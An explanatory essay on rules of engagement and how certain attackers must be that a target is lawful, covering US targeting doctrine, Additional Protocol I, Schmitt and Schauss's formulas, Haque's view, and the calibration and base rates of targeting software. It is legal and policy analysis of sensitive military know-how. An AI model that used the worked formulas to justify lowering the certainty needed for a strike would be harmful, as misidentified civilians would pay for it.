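# Rules of engagement when a target's identity is uncertain: who makes the judgement in human-machine targeting

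## What are rules of engagement, and who decides that a strike complies with them?

Rules of engagement are a state's or a commander's orders on when, against whom and how armed forces may use force. They apply in peacekeeping as well as in war. In an armed conflict, they may be stricter than the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) but never looser. Before a strike, someone has to make the judgement call that the evidence is good enough to treat a particular person, vehicle or building as a lawful target and attack it. For most of military history, people made this call from what they saw, heard or read in reports. Software now finds, ranks and recommends targets. A commander still gives formal approval, but part of the judgement has passed to whoever supplies the data and sets the thresholds and the pace of work.

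### Where the rules come from

At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* counts the order as an early example because it set when infantry could use deadly force. Modern rules are longer and more complex because they have to combine law, national policy and operational needs.

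The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for US military lawyers, has examples of each. Domestic and international law restrain the commander, and in a peace operation a UN Security Council resolution may define what force is allowed. As a matter of policy, a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits because it worries about world opinion. The operation may also call for restraint, for instance to avoid making a possible opponent feel driven to fire in self-defence. Lawyers help draft the rules, but commanders are ultimately responsible for them.

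Most actual rules of engagement are secret, including much of the 2005 edition of the US standing rules. The best public substitute is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which contains a menu of model rules that any state can adapt. States differ on what a commander may do when no rule covers an action. Under the Sanremo model, the commander must assume that there is no authority for it beyond self-defence, and so must request permission. American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic without asking until someone restricts it, except those that need approval from higher up.

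Orders can be more restrictive than the law, as limits on civilian casualties show. The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a family of three lives above an enemy headquarters. A lawyer might well conclude that three deaths would not be excessive, given the value of the headquarters. But Cole and colleagues explain that a higher authority may forbid any attack that staff expect to kill a specified number of civilians, or to cause any collateral damage at all. If the orders forbid strikes with three or more expected civilian deaths, the commander may not order this strike even though it is lawful. Such limits generally do not apply to self-defence.

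### Status and conduct

Forces may attack a target because of its status or its conduct. Once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members on sight based on that status, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. US troops may attack anyone else only in response to a hostile act, such as an attack on them, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. According to the Operational Law Handbook, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

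This affects who judges, because few people have the authority to declare a force hostile, but anyone, down to the soldier at a checkpoint, may judge that an attack is imminent. Once a force has been declared hostile, the soldier's job is to match a person to a category that somebody else has defined. The evidence differs too. To judge whether an attack is imminent, Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention, and list signs such as an aimed weapon or an aircraft on an attack profile, while warning that no checklist is conclusive. They also suggest testing intent with a radio query, a warning shot, or a change of course to see whether the other ship follows, though these signs and tests help little when the target is a building.

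Rules based on status and rules based on conduct overlap somewhat. The Sanremo model rule on hostile forces is about status, but alongside the enemy's soldiers it includes civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, which is a matter of conduct.

### A planned strike on a building

In a hypothetical case, an army suspects that a long, low building on the edge of a town houses a workshop where enemy soldiers assemble attack drones. American doctrine is public and detailed enough to follow the case through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

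Before anyone has singled out the building, the senior commander of the operation sets priorities, lays down criteria for finding and identifying targets, and decides who else may validate them. If drone production is a high priority, analysts will look for drone workshops.

An intelligence analyst then notices vans that come at night, reads an intercepted call about propellers, and nominates the building as a target. The evidence goes into an electronic target folder. The analyst vouches for the building's function. US doctrine defines a target partly by function, as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. (NATO's definition is broader, and the United States has recorded a reservation to it.) The analyst relies on the sensors, the translator of the call, and an older database entry about the site.

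Intelligence agencies can vet the target by checking whether the analyst has characterised it correctly. Vetting is optional, and commanders request it when they see a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. Errors that nobody suspects are therefore the least likely to be vetted. If the agencies doubt the characterisation, their reply informs the commander about the uncertainty but does not stop the strike or change the commander's authority.

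Next, a board validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A military lawyer advises, and can confirm that a drone workshop full of enemy soldiers is a lawful target and that the orders allow an attack on one. But the lawyer relies on the analyst's finding in the folder that this building is such a workshop.

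A targeteer, the specialist who matches weapons to targets, works out which bomb to use and where it should land. Trained and certified staff then produce a collateral damage estimate, the forecast of civilian harm before a strike. They can vouch for what a given bomb would do to given surroundings, such as breaking windows and putting a family across the road in some danger. But they assume that the building and the people inside have been correctly identified. If the target folder describes the occupants as soldiers, their deaths do not count as civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a strike to be approved on the estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

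Targeteers condense the target folder into a brief for the approving commander, the officer with authority to order the strike, and planners then present a summary of the whole plan. The commander vouches that the military gain justifies the risk and that the strike should go ahead. A good commander will ask questions, but the brief leaves out most of what the analyst saw, so the person with the most authority over the strike may know less about the building than anyone else in the chain except the pilot.

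The operator here is the pilot, who carries out the strike. Crews and unit planners check that the location is accurate and that the reasons for the attack still hold. They also need positive identification, which means establishing, to the standard set by the rules of engagement, that the proposed target is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tie the term to observable characteristics, such as what a crew can see, electronic emissions or the reply from an identification transponder. Looking helps a great deal with a tank in the open, but a pilot over the workshop sees only a roof. The pilot can confirm that this is the building in the folder, but has to trust everyone who worked on the target earlier about what goes on inside.

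Rules of engagement may specify how a target must be identified. One of the model rules by Cole and colleagues accepts only visual identification, which includes the use of binoculars and periscopes. Others require a set number of methods from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the object's past track. Others forbid the use of information from a named source, and a state that distrusted a targeting program could presumably use such a rule to exclude it.

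After the strike, staff assess the damage to the target, the weapon's performance and the collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again. These tasks don't include reviewing the original identification of the target, though a review may become necessary if staff find that civilians were killed.

### When the target appears during operations

Suppose that a surveillance drone spots a pickup leaving the town with long tubes under a tarpaulin. Nobody has a target folder on it. The American term for what follows is dynamic targeting, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors fix the pickup's position, and analysts use the same pictures for positive identification. While someone keeps the vehicle in view, staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the collateral damage and ask for approval. The whole process may take minutes.

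The same general intelligence standards apply as for the workshop, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know the target in less detail. They consider target development complete once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves a good deal to the judgement of the people on shift. One aircraft with cameras and weapons can carry out nearly the whole sequence with a much shorter approval process. Two or three people looking at the same screen may then fill the roles of analyst, targeteer and operator, and nobody new to the case reads the folder. However, a crew watching the pickup depends less on old records than a pilot flying over the workshop does.

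Commanders save time by making some decisions in advance. For a few time-sensitive targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction, the senior commander accepts a higher risk beforehand, and a lower command post with better information about events may have the authority to strike. Whoever wrote the criteria for recognising a rocket launcher made part of the judgement about this pickup before it left the garage. The detailed US manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders know more about the order of the steps than about the thresholds applied at each one.

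### Four questions behind one approval

Approval of a strike covers four questions that people often treat as one: whether this is the object the attacker meant to hit, whether it is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the orders permit the strike.

A strike can go wrong because it hits the wrong object or because the attackers were wrong about what the intended object was. If a pilot sent to bomb a workshop hits the warehouse next door, the mistake is about which object was hit, however good the intelligence on the workshop was. If the pilot hits the intended building but it became a clinic two years ago, the mistake is about what the building was. Better coordinates would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

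Uncertainty about a target's identity directly affects whether it is the intended object and whether it is a lawful target, and through those questions it affects the other answers. Staff weighed the expected harm against the military advantage of destroying a workshop, but destroying a clinic has no such advantage. The people left out of the casualty estimate as soldiers were patients and nurses, so the strike far exceeded a casualty limit that it had seemed to meet easily. Everyone after the analyst may have reached these wrong answers by reasoning correctly from the folder.

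The model targeting checklist by Cole and colleagues separates the legal and policy questions well. Its ten questions include whether the orders give authority to attack, whether the target is on a no-strike list, whether another target would offer the same advantage at less risk to civilians, and whether the harm would be excessive. Each "yes" or "no" leads to the next question or to an instruction not to attack. But the blanks for a description of the target and a grid reference come above the first question, so somebody has already identified the target before the questions begin. The third question, whether the target makes an effective contribution to enemy military action, also allows only "yes" or "no", not "probably". How certain the attacker has to be is a separate legal question, which the form leaves to the person filling it in.

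### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who approves or rejects them; the US military's Maven system is a well-known example. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees; developers now train much of it on data. The paper treats intelligence processing and target nomination separately. In the workshop example, a program that processes intelligence might pick out the vans from weeks of drone video and leave the analyst to work out what they mean, while one that nominates targets would propose the building as a target.

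Such software can be used at almost any stage of targeting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes uses in tracking, attack planning and damage assessment, as well as target lists that software compiles by comparing a person's pattern of life with those of existing suspects. An autonomous weapon is used only in the execution of the mission, because once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

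The usual dividing line between autonomous weapons and decision support is whether a person approves each strike. People also make decisions about autonomous weapons, but these are general and made in advance, such as which types of object the weapon may attack. With decision support, a person decides whether to strike a particular building or pickup. The difference matters most when the machine is wrong, for example when it marks a civilian or civilian object as a military target (a false positive). An autonomous weapon will then attack unless something stops it, whereas a false positive from decision support does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

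The same weapon can fall on either side of the line, depending on its settings and the orders of the day. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target by itself.

How people use these systems can also blur the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon may be able to veto an attack, but it goes ahead if the operator does nothing. With decision support, there is no attack unless the commander acts. This is a safeguard as long as the commander has the time and information to say no. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a passive approver of the system's recommendations, and this kind of approval is hard to distinguish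 from leaving a veto unused.

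## How certain must an attacker be that the target is lawful?

The law of armed conflict does not set a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Attackers must check what they are about to hit and, if still in doubt, lean towards treating it as civilian. They may lawfully attack with some doubt remaining, but states and scholars disagree about how much is allowed.

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

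### Verification and doubt

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If the target later turns out not to be one, the attackers must call off or pause the attack. For the suspected drone workshop, the planners must check the building before the strike, and the pilot must turn back if they see children filing out of it.

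An attacker may still be in doubt after checking a target. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action must presume that it is not.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, explain in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), part of a series of blog posts on Articles of War, that Article 52's rule on doubt about objects leaves out means of transport and communication facilities. The rule also applies only to doubt about how the enemy is using an object now, not to doubt about its location or intended future use. It therefore does not cover the pickup with tubes under its tarpaulin, though Article 50 still protects the driver. However,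 the international lawyer Michael Schmitt and the US Army lawyer Michael Schauss consider it self-evident, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects outside this rule.

Read literally, both articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. No army fights that way, and Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, knows of no authority or scholar who thinks the law demands such certainty. There is also broad agreement that speculation is never enough. The dispute is over how much certainty, between speculation and the absence of all doubt, an attacker needs.

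How much checking Article 57 requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". A 1980 weapons treaty defines it as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and France adopted this definition for Protocol I when they ratified it. In 1956 the Red Cross had proposed requiring all possible precautions, but government experts later rejected this as unworkable. The Protocol's drafters also considered "reasonable", but some found it too subjective.

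An attacker may therefore weigh the disadvantages of taking another look. When assessing a precaution, the US Defense Department considers its effect on the mission, the danger to US forces, the likely benefit to civilians, the expense, and whether it would rule out other options. Some authors hold that attackers never have to accept extra danger to their own troops to protect civilians. Schmitt and Schauss call this position extreme. In their view, danger to the troops counts against a precaution but does not automatically excuse the attacker from taking it.

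The duty to verify continues even after the evidence is good enough for an attack. As Schmitt and Schauss read Article 57, an attacker with any doubt that is more than speculative must use any feasible means left to resolve it. Suppose a commander is 90% sure about the workshop and could be 99% sure by waiting an hour, with no disadvantage to anyone. The commander has to wait, even if 90% would have been enough in an emergency.

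Several states that joined the Protocol read its doubt rules narrowly. Britain presumes that a person is a civilian only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Britain and France hold that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. Under Norway's military manual, commanders weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Denmark's manual has a section on cases where the presumption does not apply. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine contained a presumption for objects but none for persons.

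### The American Law of War Manual

American military lawyers had objected to the doubt rules long before the Defense Department published its Law of War Manual in 2015. In a 1985 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the rule for persons because guerrillas might find it useful to pass as civilians. The Manual, the department's main legal guidance on war, also flatly denied that customary law presumed anyone or anything to be civilian. It said such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians, but it forbade attacks based on speculation. Amendments in December 2016 moved the passage but did not change the position.

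On July 31, 2023, the department reversed its position and required commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, called this a legal duty when she announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. A new section of the manual gives examples of feasible verification, including observing the target with surveillance aircraft and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals. Such reviews matter if a building has changed hands, as a former military building in Minab, Iran, had before American forces struck the school there in 2026.

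Nasu and Watts think the department went too far. The Protocol's rules apply only once an attacker has doubts, whereas the new presumption requires soldiers to start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. They fear this will make troops hesitate and make it easier for enemies to accuse them of unlawful killing.

Voss expects less to change. The old Manual already ruled out speculation, so a commander needed some evidence before attacking, and the amount needed should be the same under either wording. The main difference may be psychological, because a commander who starts by presuming the target is civilian may be harder to persuade otherwise than one who starts with no presumption. Nobody seems to have tested this on commanders.

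Neither version of the Manual specifies how much evidence a commander needs. Brian Cox, who advised on American targeting under the old rule, complains in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that military lawyers must now advise commanders on a presumption without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes it. The complaint is fair, but the old standard of good faith did not specify a degree either. The revised Manual requires commanders to exercise professional judgement and hold an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage. The Manual does not weight these factors and rejects any fixed standard of proof.

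The revision also mentions practices that reduce the cognitive biases behind misidentification, such as training and red-teaming, in which colleagues look for faults in a plan. But it classes them as extra precautions that the law does not require. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, disagrees in his contribution to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). He argues that if a military knows that bias causes misidentifications and knows how to reduce it, doing so is surely part of taking feasible precautions. On that reading, a force that gives its staff targeting software without preparing them for known errors of judgement could breach the duty to verify.

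The Defense Department does not appear to have published a revision of the Manual since July 2023. In August 2026, its legal office still referred readers to the Manual on a web page titled *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, but did not give the date of the edition.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Some orders and policies have stated how certain an attacker must be. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the US military adopted positive identification for ground combat and defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. American ground commands printed the definition on the cards that summarised the rules of engagement for their troops.

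In May 2013, the Obama White House set a higher standard for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The law did not require this standard, which the White House adopted as policy.

Neither "near certainty" nor "reasonable certainty" corresponds to a number. Schmitt and Schauss dislike even the word "positive" in "positive identification", because it suggests a fixed threshold where the law has none. They also caution against treating American practice as evidence of what the law requires, since rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. A government can therefore lower its standard from "near certainty" to "reasonable certainty" overnight without changing the law, and if its rules of engagement are secret, the public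 may never find out.

Pete Hegseth, who became US defense secretary in January 2025, has openly criticized such limits. In September 2025 he told generals and admirals at Quantico that their troops would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". He used the phrase again at a news conference on March 2, 2026, early in the war with Iran, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026).

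These statements did not change any published standard of certainty. The Law of War Manual still contains the presumption of civilian status, and in August 2026 the department told Congress it had a strong record of complying with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls such language a facade and cites strikes in Yemen in April 2025 that, by the department's own count, killed more than 150 civilians.

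Outsiders cannot tell whether American forces now need less certainty than they did in 2024, because the current orders and targeting doctrine are unpublished. In early 2025 Hegseth relaxed the limits that the Obama and Biden administrations had placed on strikes away from conventional battlefields, according to a press report relayed by The Hill. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, with added material on artificial intelligence and on reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg reporters saw the new edition, and NDTV carried their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest edition open to the public is from 2018.

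Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished the civilian environment teams, which helped limit harm to civilians during operations. The number of staff working to prevent and investigate civilian casualties fell by about 90%, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. The Pentagon's inspector general found in spring 2026 that the cuts may have violated the law, and officials later considered restoring up to half of the posts.

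Such cuts can weaken verification without any change to the rules, because what is feasible depends partly on who is available to check. If nobody has the job of finding out how civilians use a building, a planner can truthfully report that there was no time to find out. But the Manual refers to resources "reasonably" available, so a critic could argue that a state can't reduce its legal duty by dismissing the people who carry it out.

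### A fixed threshold or a sliding scale

The simplest rule would be a single minimum probability for all attacks. Soldiers could learn it, and investigators could check whether they had met it. "More likely than not" is an obvious candidate. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare uses this phrase for forecasting civilian harm and military advantage, but not for identifying a target. The standard would be very permissive for identification. If a force struck 100 buildings and each had a 55% chance of being military, it would hit about 45 civilian buildings while obeying the rule every time.

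A threshold of 95% would reduce the mistakes to about five. But it would stop soldiers from firing on a house that is probably, but not quite certainly, the source of the mortar rounds falling on them. It is hard to find one number that suits both a planned attack on a workshop and an exchange of mortar fire.

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, has proposed several thresholds, borrowing from the US constitutional law of searches. In Schmitt and Schauss's summary, an attacker needs only reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take part in the fighting. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, the standard would be close to clear and convincing proof. Corn's tiers are easier to teach than a general appeal to circumstances, but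 a commander who is unsure what a target is may also be unsure which tier it belongs to.

The Red Cross prefers a sliding standard. Its 2009 guidance bases the required certainty on what an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to troops or civilians. An attacker who can easily learn more therefore has little justification for acting on weak evidence. Many military lawyers also accept a sliding scale, but its supporters disagree about how far the required certainty may fall when the target is valuable.

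### The Schmitt and Schauss formulas

Schmitt and Schauss express their version of the sliding scale in formulas. They insist that commanders should use the formulas to help them think, not to calculate, since nobody can measure the value of a life or a destroyed headquarters. Invented numbers are still useful for seeing how the terms in the formulas relate to each other.

Suppose that the suspect building is either a drone workshop or a joinery where nine civilians work. On the question of identity, Schmitt and Schauss allow an attack if

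VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

The left side is the value of the desired effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it. The right side is the value of the unintended harm, if the attacker has misidentified the target, multiplied by its probability. Both probabilities break down further:

PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PUH = PTM × PKD

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| VDE | Value of the desired effect | 100, for a month with few drone attacks |
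| PTI | Probability that the identification is right | 0.8 |
| PKD | Probability that the strike kills or destroys what it is aimed at | 0.9 |
| NKD | How closely the destruction is linked to the desired effect | 0.5, because the enemy has a second workshop |
| VUH | Value of the harm if the identification is wrong | 150, at 15 for each joiner and 15 for the building |
| PTM | Probability that the identification is wrong | 0.2 |

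The value lies in what destroying the building achieves, not in the building itself. If the enemy had ten workshops, destroying one would achieve little, so NKD would be lower. PKD appears on both sides but can differ between them. For example, a bomb chosen for a hardened military building may do even more damage if the building turns out to be an ordinary joinery.

With these figures, PDE is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the left side is 36. PUH is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the right side is 27. The identification is good enough because the left side is larger.

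The formula also yields the lowest acceptable certainty. If PKD is the same on both sides it cancels out, and since PTM is simply 1 − PTI, the condition becomes

PTI > VUH ÷ (VUH + VDE × NKD)

For the workshop this is 150 ÷ (150 + 50), so the attacker has to be more than 75% sure. If the workshop mattered less and the effect were worth 20, the threshold would rise to about 94%. If soldiers there were preparing drones for a devastating attack tonight and the effect were worth 600, the threshold would drop to 33%.

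That last result is troubling, because it would allow a strike on a building that is twice as likely to be a joinery as a drone workshop. Schmitt and Schauss do not work out such a case, and they would object to deciding it by arithmetic. But they accept that a very valuable attack may be justified despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, and the only minimum level of certainty they recognise is that the attacker must not be speculating. It is hard to see how a commander who thinks the building is probably a joinery could attack it and still respect the presumption that it is civilian, or hold the honest belief that the American Manual requires.

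The other three formulas apply the same method to different duties. An attack is disproportionate if

Σ [VCIV × PCD] is excessive relative to VDE × PDE

VCIV is the value of each civilian or civilian object that the strike might harm incidentally, PCD is the probability of that harm, and Σ means the sum over all of them. Suppose a family of three lives across the road. If each person has a value of 15 and a 10% chance of being killed, the family adds 4.5 to the sum. Their house, with a value of 15 and a 20% chance of serious damage, adds 3. The total of 7.5 is well below 36. Even a total slightly above 36 would not be "excessive", because that requires a significant imbalance.

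Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, would count the family differently, without discounting the harm by its probability. They would count the harm in full if the attacker expects it, and not at all if it is speculative. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority because they don't want a real but modest risk to be left out of the sum. Neither method counts the joiners, and nor would any collateral damage estimate.

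A precaution is not feasible if

Σ [VNMC × PNMC] is excessive relative to Σ [VCIV × PCD]

VNMC is the value of a negative military consequence of taking the precaution, and PNMC is its probability. Suppose that the commander could keep a surveillance drone over the building for another day. This would take the drone away from other work, a loss of 5 that is certain. There is also a 20% chance that the enemy will clear out the workshop in the meantime and the attacker will lose the expected gain of 36, which adds 7.2. The total loss is 12.2. The civilian harm at stake is 27 for the joiners and 7.5 for the family, or 34.5 in total. The military loss is not excessive, so the commander has to keep watching, and striking today would be unlawful even though the evidence was good enough for an attack.

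Suppose that during the day soldiers carry drone parts inside, and the probability of a correct identification rises to 0.95. The expected gain goes up to about 43, and the expected harm from a mistake drops to about 7. The remaining question is whether to warn the family. The Protocol requires a warning if an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and for Schmitt and Schauss they do not permit it if

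Σ [VNMC × PNMC] is excessive relative to Σ [VNECP × PNECP]

VNECP and PNECP are the value and probability of negative effects on the civilian population. They cover more than death, injury and damage, because the duty to warn applies whenever an attack may affect civilians. If a warning led the family to pack the car hurriedly, the soldiers would probably notice and leave with the drones. A 90% chance of losing the gain is an expected loss of about 38. The negative effects on civilians come to about 16, made up of about 14 for the joiners and the family and perhaps 2 for disruption to the neighbourhood. A reasonable commander might strike without a warning, though another might find 38 against 16 too close.

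The result in this case depends heavily on the inputs. Somebody had to estimate the 0.8 probability of a correct identification, and a program's confidence score of 0.8 would not necessarily mean the same thing. The attacker also estimates the value of the effect. A commander who exaggerates a target's importance lowers the amount of evidence needed to strike it, and eagerness to hit an important target may also make the evidence look better than it is. A fixed threshold would avoid the first problem but not the second.

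### Haque's higher floor

Adil Haque, an American law professor, also lets the required certainty vary with the stakes, but he sets a minimum that military value cannot lower. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his view, an attacker must at least reasonably believe that a person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. It must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify any belief, so a single anonymous tip would not be enough, even if nothing contradicted it.

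Above this floor, the required certainty rises as the military danger of holding fire falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, Haque requires the soldier to be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, the highest level of certainty he sets. If they seem about to attack roughly three people, the soldier must be reasonably confident of this. A reasonable belief is enough only if they seem about to attack substantially more people.

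Haque holds that killing is morally worse than letting die, so killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous person who may go on to kill an innocent person. The Schmitt and Schauss formula counts a civilian death the same whether the attacker causes it or fails to prevent it, unless someone deliberately sets VUH higher. The required certainty therefore rises faster in Haque's scheme than under the formula as the target becomes less important.

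His theory has no rule for buildings, but it can be applied to the people inside the workshop. If there is only a one in three chance that they are soldiers, he would forbid the strike however many lives it might save. If the chance is 80% and no attack is imminent, he would probably require more evidence, even though 75% would satisfy the formula.

Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque imports ideas from outside the law. They prefer to balance military necessity against humanity, as the law already does in the rule on proportionality. But that rule concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, while the ban on attacking civilians themselves allows no balancing against military gain. Letting military value make up for weak evidence that someone is a soldier would reintroduce some of that balancing.

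Schmitt and Schauss could reply that any rule short of complete certainty, including Haque's, accepts some mistakes in return for military benefit. This is true, so the disagreement is only about the minimum level of certainty. Haque's position on that minimum fits the text of the Protocol better, because a requirement to treat people as civilians in case of doubt is hard to reconcile with attacking people who are probably civilians. State practice supports his view less, since Britain maintains that a commander's duty to protect the troops still applies even when the doubt is substantial.

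### The reasonable commander

Lawyers assess a decision to attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances with the information available at the time. The test comes from the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried in the Hostage Case of 1947–48. In the autumn of 1944 Rendulic was retreating through Finnmark in northern Norway and expected Soviet troops to pursue him. He ordered his men to move the inhabitants out and destroy the houses so that the Soviets would find no shelter, but the Soviets did not pursue him.

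The judges thought that in hindsight the destruction might well have been unnecessary. But they judged the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic at the time and acquitted him on this charge, though they convicted him of other crimes. They reasoned that if he had weighed the factors and possibilities open to him, reaching a faulty conclusion was not a crime.

Rendulic's case concerned military necessity rather than a mistaken target, but the same principle now applies to both. The strike on the workshop is not unlawful merely because the building turned out to be a joinery, and a correct guess does not make a reckless strike lawful. Rendulic's acquittal also decided only whether he was criminally guilty, which is a narrower question than whether an attack complied with the law.

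Under this principle, "available" information includes more than what the commander has already received, because attackers have a duty to verify their targets. Otherwise, commanders could avoid blame by not seeking information. Boothby reads the law as requiring attackers to consider all relevant information that is reasonably available, though they may then rely on the parts they find most trustworthy. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in its judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position could have expected after making reasonable use of the information available.

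An honest mistake can therefore still be unreasonable. If the target folder on the workshop relies on an old database entry, a reasonable commander with a day to decide will ask how old the entry is and whether anyone has looked at the building since, but a commander under fire may have to act without asking. Voss takes the American Manual to require both honesty and reasonableness, but notes Corn's warning that the Manual's section on good faith could also support a purely subjective reading, under which honesty would be enough.

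The test is harder to apply when several people share the work. A commander may ask every sensible question and still get a wrong answer because an analyst overlooked a recent photograph. The attacking force then has not done everything feasible to verify the target, even though the commander acted reasonably on the information available. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the analyst's error can put the force in breach.

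## When is a machine's confidence score enough to justify a strike?

A confidence score cannot justify a strike by itself. The commander also needs to know how often such scores are right for the people or buildings the program is examining now, and how bad a mistaken strike would be compared with a missed target. Simple statistics can help with the first question, but the second is a moral question on which philosophers disagree.

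### What a score measures

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as "fighter" and "civilian". Developers train it on thousands of labelled cases, adjusting its internal settings so that its answers match the labels more closely. For a new case, it typically computes a raw number for each category, then converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The scores therefore look like probabilities even if the program has learned nothing useful.

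A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 people it scores at 0.9 are fighters. To test this, developers take cases kept out of the training, group them by score and count the fighters in each group. If only 70 of every 100 people scored at 0.9 are fighters, they can correct the program by converting 0.9 to 0.7. But the test requires somebody to know the truth about each case. It is usually possible to establish whether a photograph shows a tank, but much harder to establish whether a man in a besieged city was a fighter, especially after a bomb has killed him.

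A confidence score that is well calibrated in testing may not be in the field. Suppose half the people in the test file were fighters, and nine in ten of those who scored 0.9 were fighters. A score of 0.9 was therefore nine times as common among fighters as among civilians. The army then uses the program in a city where the base rate, the share of real military targets among everything the system examines, is only 3%. There are now 97 civilians for every three fighters, so if that ratio holds, 97 civilians will score 0.9 for every 27 fighters who do. A person who scores 0.9 then has a 27 in 124 chance of being a fighter, or about 22%.

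A single score may also cover several claims. In an example from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, software reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. Confidence might be very high that the vehicle is a tank but much lower that it belongs to the enemy, which matters if both sides use the same model. An officer who sees only the 85% cannot tell which claim needs checking.

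### One million adults

Suppose an army runs a program on the records of one million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The program flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of the civilians. Its list then contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so 26% of the people on it are civilians.

The share of civilians among those flagged is so high because civilians far outnumber fighters in the population. In a quieter region with 3,000 fighters among a million adults, the same program would flag 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, so about 79% of the people on the list would be civilians.

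If the program flagged only 0.3% of the civilians in the original population, the list would contain 2,910 civilians, who would make up about 10% of it. That is close to the error rate that Israeli intelligence officers reported for Lavender, a program that marked suspected fighters in Gaza. Better software might achieve this without missing more fighters, but raising the score needed for a flag would usually cause the program to miss more of them. If a higher cutoff meant the program found only 60% of the fighters, the list would contain 18,000 fighters and the civilian share would be 14%.

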